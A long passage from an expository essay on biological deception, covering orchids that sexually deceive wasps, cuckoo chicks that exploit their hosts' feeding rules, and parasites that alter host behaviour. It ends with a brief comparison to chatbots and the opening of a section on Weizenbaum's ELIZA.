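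Male insects learn quickly. In the earlier study of *Cryptostylis* patches, about three quarters of the visitors left right after their first flower. The share of landings that led to a mating attempt fell from 33% at the first flower to 22% at the second and 11% at the third.

Males of the bee that pollinates *Ophrys sphegodes* also learn the scent of a particular flower and avoid it afterwards. Visits to this orchid are rare, so it would benefit if each male tried more than one flower. Ayasse and colleagues (2000), in *Evolution of reproductive strategies in the sexually deceptive orchid Ophrys sphegodes*, examined whether differences in scent between flowers lead males to do this, since a male that has learned to avoid one flower may still be fooled by another that smells slightly different. According to Science News' *Phew! Orchid perfume turns revolting*, a flower's scent changes after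 pollination to include more of a substance that female bees use to line their nests, which puts males off. This may send them to flowers that still need pollen.

Even so, males have not become immune to the deception. In *Sexual deception*, Lehtonen and Whitehead (2014) modelled the contest between deceiver and deceived, varying how much mimicry harms the mimic, how much a mistake harms the receiver and how common mimics are. Under a wide range of conditions, accurate mimics went on exploiting receivers that did not discriminate. A male that rejected every doubtful scent would avoid the orchids but also miss some females.

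### A signal for one species and one behaviour

Such a simple signal works on very few receivers. *Drakaea livida* has three forms that people can barely tell apart, but each has its own scent and attracts a different species of wasp. When Weinstein and colleagues offered one of these wasps, *Zaspilothynnus dilatatus*, flowers of the other two forms, no males approached. They then put out the form that normally attracts it, and males came in 24 of 29 trials.

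A signal may attract males of the wrong species without getting them to flip the hinge. At a site where the *dilatatus* form does not grow, its flowers attracted 116 males of another wasp, *Zaspilothynnus nigripes*. Only 0.9% of them flipped the hinge, compared with 27.5% of the males that landed on the form that normally attracts their species.

A male that responds to only one kind of orchid is less likely to carry its pollen to the wrong species. Schiestl and Cozzolino also note that male bees tend to fly further between visits than females do, which reduces inbreeding among the orchids. But *Morphological Continua Make Poor Species* describes sexual deception as a high-risk strategy, considerably less successful at moving pollen than falsely advertising nectar and far less successful than providing it.

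The orchid also has nothing else to offer a male that loses interest. It can't make him feed or guard the flower, and it can't try a different scent when the first one fails. All five Australian species of *Cryptostylis* depend on the same wasp, and if that wasp became scarce, a plant could not change its scent to attract another species.

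## Cuckoo chicks and the parents that feed them

A common cuckoo chick needs about five weeks of work from a pair of small birds, far more than the few minutes an orchid needs from a wasp. Biologists call this way of life brood parasitism, and *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how it works. A female cuckoo visits a nest late in the afternoon, while its owners are still laying. She removes one of their eggs and lays her own in its place in less than ten seconds. Her egg needs a day less incubation than theirs, so it hatches first. A few hours later the chick, still naked and blind, throws the other eggs and any chicks out of the nest. The hosts then feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves, even as it grows to six times their weight.

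### One mouth that sounds like several

By throwing out the other chicks, the cuckoo removes its competitors but also most of the signals that make parents bring food. Nestlings beg by calling and by opening their brightly coloured mouths, or gapes. Reed warblers see about four gapes in a typical brood but only one when raising a cuckoo. Even so, they feed a lone cuckoo about as often as an average brood of their own. Kilner and Davies (1999) found in *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?* that the cuckoo grows at a similar rate to four warbler chicks.

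In 1998 Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble reported experiments on how the cuckoo manages this. They first replaced reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo chick. The warblers fed these chicks about as often as a single chick of their own and significantly less often than they fed a cuckoo, so a large body alone does not explain the cuckoo's success.

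A cuckoo chick's call, a very fast "si-si-si-si", sounds to human ears like a whole brood of warblers. A single reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, a brood about 3.6 times, and a single cuckoo chick about 5.6 times. Blackbird and thrush chicks call only about once a second. When Davies, Kilner and Noble played cuckoo calls through a loudspeaker beside reed warbler nests that held a blackbird or thrush chick, the warblers fed the chick as much as they would feed a cuckoo. Recordings of a warbler brood had the same effect.

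To test whether any extra begging would have the same effect, the team also played calls at nests that held the warblers' own broods. The calls of a cuckoo or a brood made the parents bring more food, but those of a single warbler chick made no difference.

Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*, then worked out what the parents respond to. They adjust their feeding both to the area of open gape they see and to the rate of calling they hear, which together are a better guide to the chicks' hunger than either alone. As a simplified version of this rule, suppose that the feeding rate is

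F = aG + bC

where G is the gape area, C is the number of calls per second, and a and b are the weights the parents give to each. A cuckoo has a smaller G than a brood, so it can get the same F only with a larger C. On the figures above it makes 2 more calls per second than a brood, and these would have to count for as much as the gape area it lacks. To a warbler, then, the cuckoo looks like less than a brood and sounds like more than one.

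The parents' rule works well in ordinary nests. A warbler chick that called as fast as a cuckoo would make all the effort but share the extra food with its siblings, so it has less to gain from exaggerating. The cuckoo eats all the food its calls bring. Kilner and Davies found that its begging still varies with its hunger, so the parents get some accurate information about how hungry the chick is, but none about whose chick it is.

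### A false mouth on the wing

The Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo chick also grows up alone, in the nest of a bush robin, but it makes up for the gapes of the missing nestmates with a visual signal. It has a patch of bare yellow skin on each wing, which it displays almost every time a parent arrives with food. *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition* (Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda, 2005) reports that the patch is very similar in colour to the inside of the chick's mouth.

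Tanaka and Ueda (2005), in *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging*, argued that the parents respond as if there were more than one chick. When Tanaka and Ueda painted the chicks' wing patches black, the chicks got less food. The patches don't look much like open mouths, according to Live Science's *Murder and Deceit*, but the nest is fairly dark. As with the red rod that gull chicks peck at, a few features in the right place seem to be enough to trigger the response.

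In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) reddened the gapes of some robin, dunnock and reed warbler nestlings, and the parents fed these nestlings no more than the others. The experiment tested whether the common cuckoo's gape, which is redder than that of its hosts' chicks, is a supernormal stimulus, as biologists had often supposed. *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos* objects that earlier experiments on gape colour took no account of how birds see. Birds see differently from people, so a red that looks vivid to an experimenter may not look vivid to a robin.

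### Chicks that adjust their calls

Unlike orchids, some cuckoo chicks can change their signal to suit the receiver. Australia's Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo lays its eggs mainly in the nests of superb fairy-wrens and sometimes in those of buff-rumped thornbills. The chicks of these two hosts have different begging calls. The cuckoo chick matches the call of whichever host is raising it, even though it has thrown out the host chicks it might have copied.

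In *Socially Acquired Host-Specific Mimicry and the Evolution of Host Races*, Langmore, Maurer and colleagues (2008) moved cuckoo eggs from fairy-wren nests to thornbill nests. All the chicks began with the fairy-wren call. Their calls then became more variable and within days resembled those of thornbill chicks. In *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds*, ten Cate (2021) says the chicks had changed the call's length and range of pitch.

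Langmore and colleagues concluded that the foster parents had shaped the calls. A chick that varies its call may get more food after some versions and so repeat those. *Tricking Parents* (2021), a review of how parasitic chicks manipulate their hosts, points out that nobody had yet played the different calls to thornbills to test whether the birds bring more food when a call more closely matches those of their own chicks. Other birds do learn in a similar way. Ten Cate describes an experiment in which budgerigars got food whenever their calls came closer to a target sound. Their calls moved towards the target although the birds had never heard it.

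If this explanation is right, the bronze-cuckoo chick does some optimising of its own, using food as feedback. Natural selection supplies the first call and the tendency to vary it, and the chick refines the call through a few days of trial and error. It has to remember which calls brought food, but it doesn't need to know anything about thornbills.

The common cuckoo may do something similar. In 2006, Joah Madden and Davies moved cuckoo eggs and newly hatched cuckoo chicks from reed warbler nests to dunnock nests, and the chicks developed calls like those of cuckoos that dunnocks normally raise. In playbacks, dunnocks brought more food in response to these calls than to those of cuckoos from warbler nests, while reed warblers and robins did the opposite. However, *Tricking Parents* cites two later studies that compared cuckoos raised by different hosts and did not find the expected differences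 in their calls. Common cuckoos may often rely on one fast call that works fairly well on many hosts.

### How far the call works

Reed warblers bring a cuckoo chick only about as much food as a normal brood, although people sometimes describe the chick as a stimulus that its hosts can't resist. The warblers will work harder than that, at least for a short time, if someone adds chicks to their nest. Davies suggests that the cuckoo may gain nothing by demanding more than its hosts can keep up for weeks. The feeding rate may therefore be modest partly because the chick limits its demands, and not only because the parents limit their effort.

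The experiment with barn swallows, which brought no extra food when they heard cuckoo calls, is a more direct test. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* describes work at 93 nests in north-eastern China over three breeding seasons. The researchers counted the parents' visits during an hour of silence and an hour of each recording. The recordings were of swallow chicks, cuckoos from the nests of Oriental reed warblers (the usual local host), and a cuckoo that swallows had raised. Males made fewer visits during both kinds of cuckoo call, while females made fewer only during the calls of cuckoos from warbler nests.

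It is less certain that the calls deterred the swallows. The recordings of the swallow-raised cuckoo all came from one chick, about 20 days old, while the nestlings in the experiment were about 12 days old. Both cuckoo recordings were also quieter than the swallow recording, at about 62 and 59 decibels against 66. When the researchers analysed the 2023 data separately from the earlier years, even the calls of swallow chicks had no significant effect on the males in either set, which makes the playback a weak test of cuckoo calls. The safest conclusion is that the cuckoo call, which works very well on reed warblers, doesn't work on every bird that might hear it.

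The cuckoo chick's call also works on birds that aren't the cuckoo's regular hosts. Red-winged blackbirds, a North American species that common cuckoos don't parasitise, brought more food when they heard the cuckoo's call than when they heard that of the brown-headed cowbird, a parasite they do encounter. But in another experiment, Bell's vireos fed a lone cowbird chick less than a normal brood, despite its fast and repetitive calls. The effect seems to depend on how each parent species weighs what it hears and sees, which a chick can't tell in advance.

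### Why hosts sometimes accept odd eggs

Reed warblers will feed any chick in their nest, but they can be selective about eggs. Davies and Michael Brooke put model cuckoo eggs in warblers' nests and found that the warblers rejected badly matched eggs more often than well-matched ones. The warblers were also more likely to reject a well-matched egg if it appeared at dawn or if they had seen a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. The cuckoo's habits help her get past these defences. She lays a well-matched egg in the afternoon and leaves within seconds.

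Cuckoos and their hosts seem to have evolved in response to each other. Birds that nest in holes or raise their chicks on seeds are unsuitable hosts, and they seldom reject strange eggs. This suggests that hosts evolved this defence because of cuckoos. Dunnocks are suitable hosts but don't reject strange eggs either, and the cuckoos that specialise in them lay a speckled brown egg that looks nothing like the dunnock's plain blue one.

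Rejecting eggs is risky when the cuckoo's egg is a good match. Davies and his colleagues estimated that a reed warbler that tries to reject one picks out the wrong egg 30% of the time. Even when it finds the right one, it breaks an average of half an egg of its own in getting rid of it. A warbler that rejects eggs will also sometimes throw out its own when there is no cuckoo egg in the nest. The estimates give these average numbers of surviving warbler eggs:

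| | No cuckoo egg in the nest | Cuckoo egg in the nest |
|---|---|---|
| Warbler accepts all eggs | 4 | 0 |
| Warbler tries to reject the cuckoo's | 3.6 | 1.75 |

If cuckoos lay in a proportion p of nests, the two policies do equally well when

4(1 − p) = 3.6(1 − p) + 1.75p

which gives p = 0.4/2.15, or about 19%. Below that rate, a warbler does better to accept every egg and occasionally lose a whole brood. On the fenland that Davies studied, cuckoos laid in 22% of reed warbler nests in 1985 and 9% in 1986, and the average for Britain was 6%. Warblers there accepted 97% of well-matched model eggs, but when the researchers also showed them a stuffed cuckoo, they rejected 56%.

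Warblers also defend themselves less when parasitism is less common. At Wicken Fen, the rate of parasitism fell from 22% in 1985 to between 2% and 6% in 1995–1997, and the warblers' rejection of badly matched model eggs fell from 75% to 25%. Evolution could hardly have worked so fast, so individual birds had probably adjusted to the risk.

### Why recognising chicks can be worse than accepting them all

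The same birds never reject a cuckoo chick, even though it looks far less like their own young than the cuckoo's egg looked like their own eggs. In 1993 the zoologist Arnon Lotem proposed that this is because learning what their young look like could lead hosts to reject their own chicks. Hosts learn to recognise their eggs from their first clutch. If it contains a cuckoo's egg, they may accept similar eggs for the rest of their lives, but they will still accept their own because they have seen those too. A cuckoo chick, however, is alone in the nest, so a host that learned from it would mistake it for its own young and reject every chick of its own that hatched later.

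A made-up example shows how much harm this could do. Suppose a pair breeds twice, cuckoos lay in 20% of nests, and a nest without a cuckoo produces four young. If the pair recognises a cuckoo chick and abandons it, the pair has time to raise an average of one chick in a new nest.

| First brood | Second brood | Probability | Young raised if the pair accepts any chick | Young raised if the pair learns from its first brood |
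|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 0.64 | 8 | 8 |
| Own | Cuckoo | 0.16 | 4 | 5 |
| Cuckoo | Own | 0.16 | 4 | 0 |
| Cuckoo | Cuckoo | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The pair that accepts any chick raises 6.40 young on average, and the pair that learns raises 5.92. The two policies differ only in the middle two rows, which are as likely as each other at any rate of parasitism. Learning gains one chick in the first and loses four in the second. It would be the better policy only if abandoning a cuckoo saved more than a whole brood, which is unlikely because the cuckoo has already thrown out the hosts' eggs. Hosts can therefore stay exploitable as long as the defence loses them more young than the deception does.

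Lotem's argument implies that parents should be choosier when parasites grow up alongside their own young, because the parents then see both. Some evidence fits this. Grayish baywings, a South American host, stop feeding young shiny cowbirds that leave the nest with baywing chicks, but *Tricking Parents* reports that they keep feeding cowbirds that grew up without baywing chicks.

### Hosts that abandon cuckoo chicks

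Superb fairy-wrens do reject cuckoo chicks, even though each chick is alone in the nest. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003), in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection*, found that fairy-wrens abandoned 40% of nests with a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick and all nests with a lone shining bronze-cuckoo chick. The shining bronze-cuckoo only occasionally lays in fairy-wren nests. The fairy-wrens never abandoned their own broods. When a female rejects a cuckoo chick, she stops feeding it and starts building another nest, and the chick starves.

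Fairy-wrens may escape Lotem's trap because their main cue for rejecting a chick is that it is alone in the nest, when they usually raise three or four. A parent doesn't have to learn what its chicks look like to use that cue, so a cuckoo in the first brood can't mislead it in the same way. Kilner's group at the University of Cambridge reports that fairy-wrens are also more likely to reject a chick whose call sounds wrong, and that they get better at spotting cuckoos once they have raised their own young. *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield's Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens* (2010) argues that rejection has led bronze-cuckoo chicks to evolve to resemble fairy-wren chicks.

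Looking like the host's young doesn't always protect a cuckoo chick. In New Caledonia, shining bronze-cuckoo chicks look very much like the young of their host, the fan-tailed gerygone, but the gerygones rejected the cuckoo chicks in all 15 nests sampled, usually within a day of hatching. *Tricking Parents* notes that nobody knows how they do it.

Grim (2006), in *The evolution of nestling discrimination by hosts of parasitic birds*, gives another reason why hosts rarely reject cuckoo chicks. Hosts that throw out most cuckoo eggs seldom meet a cuckoo chick, so there is little selection for a second defence. This fits the fairy-wrens, since the bronze-cuckoo easily evades their egg defences. It doesn't explain the dunnock, which rejects neither eggs nor chicks.

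The dunnock may not have had time to evolve a defence. Brown-headed cowbirds have spread across North America in the past two centuries as people cleared the forests, and they now lay eggs in the nests of forest birds that had rarely met them before. These forest birds reject cowbird eggs less often than the grassland species that have lived with cowbirds for much longer, even after allowing for how much each host loses to them. Davies concludes that some hosts accept a parasite because resisting would harm them more, while others would do better to resist but have not yet evolved a defence.

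## Parasites that change their hosts' behaviour

A cuckoo chick can influence a warbler only through the warbler's eyes and ears, but a parasite inside its host's body can bypass the senses and act on hormones, immune signals, muscles or nerve cells. Many infected animals behave in ways that seem to help the parasite spread. It is often hard to tell whether the parasite evolved to cause the behaviour or the host is simply ill.

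### A virus gene and a climbing caterpillar

Caterpillars of the spongy moth (formerly the gypsy moth) climb trees to feed on leaves at night and hide from birds by day in bark crevices or on the ground. Those dying of a baculovirus, a type of virus that infects insects, instead climb to the treetop and stay there. Their bodies then liquefy and release millions of virus particles, which rain helps to spread. Biologists have known of this "tree-top disease" for more than a century.

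Hoover, Grove and colleagues suspected that a single virus gene, *egt*, changes the behaviour of infected caterpillars (*A Gene for an Extended Phenotype*, 2011). The gene codes for an enzyme that inactivates the caterpillar's moulting hormone by attaching a sugar to it. They infected caterpillars with six versions of the virus: two natural strains, two in which another gene interrupted *egt*, and two in which they had put *egt* back. Each caterpillar lived in a tall plastic bottle with food at the bottom and a mesh lining to climb on.

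Caterpillars infected with the natural strains of the virus died high up in the bottle. Those infected with a strain that lacked a working *egt* gene died lower down, and those infected with a strain in which the gene had been restored died high up again. The restoration suggests that the difference came from losing *egt*, not from other damage done to the virus when the gene was disrupted.

All the infected caterpillars behaved similarly until late in the infection. Those whose virus lacked *egt* then returned to the bottom and died there, while the others stayed high up. Hoover and colleagues pointed out that low levels of the hormone might make caterpillars less sick, letting them look for leaves for longer.

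Later work on a different moth and its baculovirus supports this kind of explanation. *Parasitic Manipulation of Host Behaviour* (2015) reports that *egt* delayed the caterpillars' death. Caterpillars infected with a virus lacking the gene died before reaching the stage at which the others climbed. On this account, *egt* keeps the caterpillar alive long enough to climb, and something else makes it climb.

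The gene also matters less in some other baculoviruses. Ros, van Houte and colleagues (2015) asked in *Baculovirus-induced tree-top disease* whether it has the same role across the family. *High-resolution analysis of baculovirus-induced host manipulation in the domestic silkworm, Bombyx mori* reports that deleting the gene from two of these viruses, including the one that infects silkworms, did not change the hosts' behaviour. Another gene, *ptp*, affects how far caterpillars infected with either virus wander. Deleting it from one of the two viruses reduced wandering but did not change how high the caterpillars climbed.

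One gene can therefore determine where a spongy moth caterpillar dies, but its effect on climbing may not be the reason the virus has it. A gene that keeps the host alive longer also gives the virus more time to multiply.

### A fungus and a fly's clock

The fungus *Entomophthora muscae* kills flies around sunset. It grows in the fly's blood and feeds first on its stored fat. When the food runs out, the fly moves to a high place, which biologists call summiting, and extends its mouthparts, which stick to the surface. Its wings then lift away from its back, and the fungus grows out through the skin and shoots its spores into the air.

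In *Neural mechanisms of parasite-induced summiting behavior in 'zombie' Drosophila* (2023), Elya, Lavrentovich and colleagues filmed infected fruit flies in narrow chambers 65 millimetres long, sloped at 30 degrees, with food at the lower end. The flies stayed near the food and moved little until about two and a half hours before they died. Their average speed then rose from 0.18 to a peak of 0.87 millimetres per second, and on average they moved upwards. Flies that died of hunger or thirst showed no such burst of movement.

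The flies moved away from the food in the same way when the chamber lay flat, and they moved down when the food was at the top. They showed a slight tendency to climb only when the food was in the middle of a longer, sloping chamber. The fungus seems mainly to make the fly walk, and a fly that starts near the ground will usually end up higher. Elya and colleagues suggest that parasites may evolve ways to increase general activity more easily than ways to act on the specific circuits for climbing.

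To find the circuit involved, the team silenced groups of neurons in 103 strains of fly and disrupted genes in about as many others. The largest effects pointed to the neurons that keep the fly's daily rhythm and to a brain region that helps control its hormones. Silencing about a dozen neurons, nearly all of them in that region, reduced the burst of walking by 60%. The team also put a heat-sensitive switch in the same neurons of healthy flies. Warming these flies raised their average speed to nearly ten times that of their siblings.

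These neurons connect to a pair of glands that make juvenile hormone, and destroying the glands reduced the burst by 72%. But synthetic versions of the hormone did not increase summiting, or restore it in flies whose glands had been damaged by a drug. Elya and colleagues suspect that the fly needs a sudden release of the hormone, which their doses did not imitate. They have not yet measured the hormone in summiting flies.

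Fungal cells crowd into the part of the brain that contains these neurons. They push the neurons aside but don't visibly destroy them, although by this stage the fungus has consumed most of the organs in the abdomen. The team also found that something in the blood of summiting flies makes other flies walk more. For part of the hour and a half after being injected with this blood, flies walked about 40% further than flies injected with blood from infected flies that were not yet summiting. Nobody has identified the substance or shown whether the fungus or the fly makes it. It is also unclear whether the fungus needs to be in the brain.

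### A fungus around an ant's muscles

In a rainforest in Thailand, a fungus of the genus *Ophiocordyceps* makes carpenter ants come down from their nests in the canopy, bite into the veins on the underside of leaves and die there (Hughes, Andersen and colleagues, 2011, *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection*). A stalk then grows out of the ant's head and drops spores on ants below. The fungus could not spread this way inside the nest, because other ants would remove the body before the stalk had grown.

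In 2017 Maridel Fredericksen, David Hughes and their colleagues published a study that found no fungal cells in the brains of ants infected with *Ophiocordyceps*, although popular accounts describe the fungus as taking over the brain. Penn State's *'Zombie ant' brains left intact by fungal parasite* explains that the researchers infected some ants with *Ophiocordyceps* and others with a fungus that attacks many kinds of insect, so that they could discount effects common to fungal infections. They cut the ants' tissue into slices 50 nanometres thick, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and trained a program to tell fungus from ant. *Ophiocordyceps* cells had spread through almost the whole body. Many had joined into networks around the muscle fibres, and others had gathered just outside the brain.

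Hughes compared the fungus to a puppeteer pulling strings. The images show where the fungus is, but they can't show that it makes the muscles contract. Hughes told Palmer (2018), in *What Zombie Ants Are Teaching Us About Fungal Infections*, that he suspected the fungus releases chemicals that cause contractions. He had no idea how the final bite happens, but thought the brain was involved. The fungus could affect the brain chemically from outside it, so the ant's behaviour may still depend on changes in its brain.

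### Rats, mice and the smell of cats

*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that can infect any warm-blooded animal but reproduces sexually only in the gut of cats. In other animals it forms cysts in the brain and muscles, which may last for the rest of the animal's life. The parasite would therefore benefit if infected rats were less afraid of cats.

Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald, in *Fatal attraction in rats infected with Toxoplasma gondii* (2000), tested whether infection changes how rats respond to the smell of cats. Webster (2025), in *Who makes the decisions?*, describes how each rat spent a night in an outdoor pen two metres square. Each corner had a nest box with a different smell, either the rat's own or that of fresh woodchips, rabbit urine or cat urine. The researchers scored 670 hours of video without knowing which rats were infected. Uninfected rats strongly avoided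 the corner that smelled of cat, while infected rats did not, and some were attracted to it.

Webster gives several reasons to think that the infected rats were not just ill. They responded to rabbit urine as uninfected rats did, and a later study found no difference in their response to mink. In her group's other experiments, infected rats ate as much as uninfected ones, held similar social ranks and mated as often. The wild rats' other parasites had no such effects on behaviour. *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways in Brains of Toxoplasma gondii Infected Rats* (House, Vyas and Sapolsky, 2011) likewise reports that infection did not change rats' responses to the smell of other predators or their behaviour in anxiety tests.

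However, Webster also found that infected rats were more active and less wary of unfamiliar food and objects. Both changes could make a rat easier for a cat to catch, but they would also expose it to other predators.

Infected mice seem to lose their caution more generally. In *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020) tested male mice 5 to 10 weeks after infecting them. The infected mice spent more time on the exposed arms of a raised maze, explored more, and readily approached an experimenter's hand, which uninfected mice avoided or tried to bury.

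The infected mice were attracted to bobcat urine when it was the only odour available, as the idea of a fatal attraction to cats predicts. But when they could choose between the smells of bobcat, fox, guinea pig and their own home, they showed no special interest in bobcat and spent more time than uninfected mice near the fox and guinea pig smells. They were also more willing to approach an anaesthetised rat, a predator of mice. An experiment that used only cat odour could therefore have made a general loss of caution look specific to cats.

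Mice with more cysts in their brains behaved more unusually, and strains of the parasite that left few cysts had much weaker effects. Boillat and colleagues also linked the severity of the behavioural changes to brain inflammation, and concluded that the immune response to the infection probably explains much of the behaviour. *Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection* adds that an anti-inflammatory drug reduces the changes.

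That review also cites evidence that inflammation isn't the whole explanation, since some strains that leave no lasting cysts in mouse brains still change behaviour. Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues (2013), in *Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii Lose Their Innate Aversion*, found that mice remained unafraid of cat urine even after they had cleared most of the parasite. Early inflammation could have caused lasting damage, but the cysts themselves don't seem to be necessary. According to the review, the effects may be specific in some host species and general in others. Infection makes mice ill, whereas rats with healthy immune systems show few outward signs of it.

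Researchers have also looked for a gene that *Toxoplasma* uses to change its host's behaviour, as the baculovirus uses *egt*. The parasite has two genes for an enzyme that makes a precursor of dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to signal to each other and that affects motivation. Webster and her colleagues found that infected cells in culture released 350% more dopamine than uninfected ones. But when other groups deleted one of the genes from the parasite, infected mice had the same dopamine levels and changes in behaviour as mice infected with the unmodified parasite. Webster thinks it is too early to dismiss the idea, partly because of her group's unpublished experiments on rats.

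### What infection does to people

About a third of people carry *Toxoplasma*, usually without symptoms. They catch it from cat faeces, undercooked meat, contaminated soil or water, or from their mothers before birth. *Is Toxoplasma Gondii Infection Related to Brain and Behavior Impairments in Humans?* (Sugden, Moffitt and colleagues, 2016) lists studies linking infection to schizophrenia, suicide attempts, traffic accidents, aggression and slow reactions. A meta-analysis of 38 studies, for example, found that infected people had 2.7 times the odds of schizophrenia.

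Some of the links between infection and personality are hard to explain by a single effect of the parasite. According to *Diseases Caused by and Behaviors Associated with Toxoplasma gondii Infection*, infected women tend to score as more trusting and self-controlled, and infected men as more suspicious and less self-controlled, compared with uninfected people of the same sex. Jaroslav Flegr and his colleagues found a similar split in an experiment on the smell of cats. Infected men found it more attractive than uninfected men did, and infected women found it less attractive than uninfected women did.

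Many of these studies recruited patients or whoever was easy to reach, which can create links that don't exist in the general population. Sugden and colleagues instead used the Dunedin study, which has followed people born in that New Zealand city in 1972 and 1973 since they were children. They tested the blood of 837 members for antibodies at age 38, then compared infected and uninfected members on psychiatric diagnoses, criminal convictions, accident claims, personality as described by people who knew them, and 14 measures of mental performance.

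They found little evidence of any effect. Suicide attempts were slightly more common among infected members, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Infected members did worse on one of the 14 measures. If infection had no effect and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference at the usual 5% level would be

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

so one poor result out of 14 is about what chance would produce. The measures overlap, which makes this figure only approximate. The study is also too small to say much about schizophrenia, because a group of 837 people will contain very few cases.

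A larger and more recent study points the other way. *Health Outcomes Associated with Asymptomatic Toxoplasma gondii Seropositivity in Young Adults* (2026) compared infected young adults across a whole country with matched uninfected ones. Over the following years, infected people had these outcomes more often:

| Outcome | Rate compared with uninfected people |
|---|---|
| Insomnia | 1.11 times |
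| Motor vehicle accidents | 1.22 times |
| Work-related accidents | 1.27 times |
| Tobacco dependence | 1.65 times |
| Suicide attempts | 1.82 times |
| Alcohol dependence | 2.32 times |

These figures make poor sampling a less likely explanation for the links. But matching can control only for differences that the researchers have measured. People who take more risks may also be more likely to eat undercooked meat, and people who work outdoors are exposed to both contaminated soil and dangerous machinery. Infection could therefore be correlated with accidents and drinking without causing either.

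### Telling a side effect from an adaptation

According to *Behavioral Immunity in Insects*, changed behaviour in an infected animal may be an adaptation of the parasite, a defence by the host, something that benefits both, or a "boring by-product" that benefits neither. Herbison, Lagrue and Poulin (2018) complain in *The missing link in parasite manipulation of host behaviour* that most studies of mechanisms never connect the parasite to the changes they report in the host's body. Without that connection, researchers can't tell manipulation from illness, and rely on a plausible story instead.

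Paper wasps infected with the insect *Xenos vesparum* become sluggish, leave their nests and gather at sites where the parasite mates. In *Zombies without puppeteers* (2026), researchers put sterile nylon threads into the abdomens of healthy workers to imitate the parasite's physical presence and measure the energy used by the immune response. The wasps with implants tended to use less energy and were more likely to leave their nests. Leaving the nest could therefore just be a wasp's response to a foreign body, though the parasite may still influence where infected wasps gather.

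A good test therefore compares infected hosts with hosts made equally ill in another way. The evidence is stronger if researchers can remove the suspected cause from the parasite and see the behaviour disappear. They also need to show that the behaviour helps the parasite spread in nature, because it is easy to invent a story about how it might help.

The spongy moth virus meets these tests best. Every version of it killed the caterpillars, and removing one gene changed where they died. The doubt about timing is about how the gene works and whether selection favoured it for this effect. The fly's burst of walking comes at a set time before death and does not occur in flies that starve, but nobody knows what in the fungus causes it. The ant's bite is also hard to explain as ordinary sickness because it happens in a place that suits the fungus so well, but its cause is also unknown.

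The case for *Toxoplasma* in rats is weaker, though still reasonable. Its best support is that infected rats respond differently to cats than to other predators, a difference the mouse experiments did not find. Webster's own early work also suggests that the parasite depends less on cats than is usually assumed. She tested a colony of rats kept in an enclosure for about three years without direct contact with cats, and 35% were infected, the same proportion as in the wild. Mothers were probably passing the infection to their young. The parasite still needs cats to reproduce sexually, but because it can also spread in other ways, it gains less from getting a rat eaten by a cat.

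A general loss of caution could be an adaptation too, because a bold mouse is easier for a cat to catch. But other predators, such as foxes, would also catch it more easily, and the parasite can't reproduce sexually in a fox. How much the parasite gains would depend on which predators live nearby, and the laboratory experiments did not measure that.

By the definition used here, *Toxoplasma* probably does not manipulate people, even if it changes their behaviour. Cats rarely eat people, so selection has had little chance to shape what the parasite does to human behaviour. Webster uses the term "constraint" for such side effects of selection in other hosts. Her example is California sea otters with brain inflammation from *Toxoplasma*, which were 3.7 times more likely to be attacked by sharks. The parasite gains nothing from these attacks, so it does not manipulate the otters either.

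### What direct access makes possible

In the best-supported cases, the parasite's mechanism is crude compared with its effect. The baculovirus enzyme only attaches a sugar to a hormone, yet it can change where a caterpillar dies. A transfusion of blood from an infected fly is enough to make another fly walk further. Caterpillars can already climb and flies can already walk, so the parasite only needs to change when they do it or for how long.

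The jewel wasp, which feeds its young on cockroaches, gets similar access with a sting. *A perspective on neuroethology* describes how the wasp first stings the cockroach in the thorax, briefly paralysing it, then guides its sting into the part of the brain that controls movement and injects more venom. When the paralysis wears off, the cockroach can walk but does not try to escape, so the wasp can lead it away and lay an egg on it. To get the same result with a display instead of venom, the wasp would have to find one that made the cockroach want to stay.

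A signal that passes through the senses has to resemble something the receiver responds to, and the receiver may overlook it, get used to it or learn to avoid it. Male wasps learn to avoid places where orchids have fooled them, and fairy-wrens abandon a chick that is alone in the nest. A chemical that reaches a neuron or a gland doesn't depend on what the host notices. The host's defences against it are its immune system and barriers such as the one between the blood and the brain, and an infection can weaken these. Elya and colleagues injected flies with a dye that doesn't normally enter the brain easily. The dye entered the brain in 59% of flies with visible infections and in 10% of flies never exposed to the fungus.

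Direct access gives these parasites only partial control over their hosts. The fungus, for example, couldn't make flies climb when their food was at the top of the chamber. Each parasite depends on a body chemistry it has adapted to, often over a very long time. The fungus and its fly hosts may have evolved together for 200 to 400 million years.

Unlike these parasites, a system that reaches people only through a screen can't act directly on their hormones or neurons. It can send only light and sound, so any effect on the body has to begin with what the person sees and hears. An alarming message can make someone's heart race, but only if they read it and believe it concerns them, and they can put the phone down. The closest human equivalent to the virus's enzyme or the wasp's venom is a drug, which neither a telephone fraudster nor a chatbot can administer, even a chatbot whose persona people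 describe as a parasite.

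## Simple scripts that move people: ELIZA and a pleading robot

In the mid-1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that communicated with users only through typed messages, on a typewriter connected to the computer. Some users came to think a person was answering. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the program in detail because he thought its magic would vanish once people saw how it worked.

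### How ELIZA produced a reply

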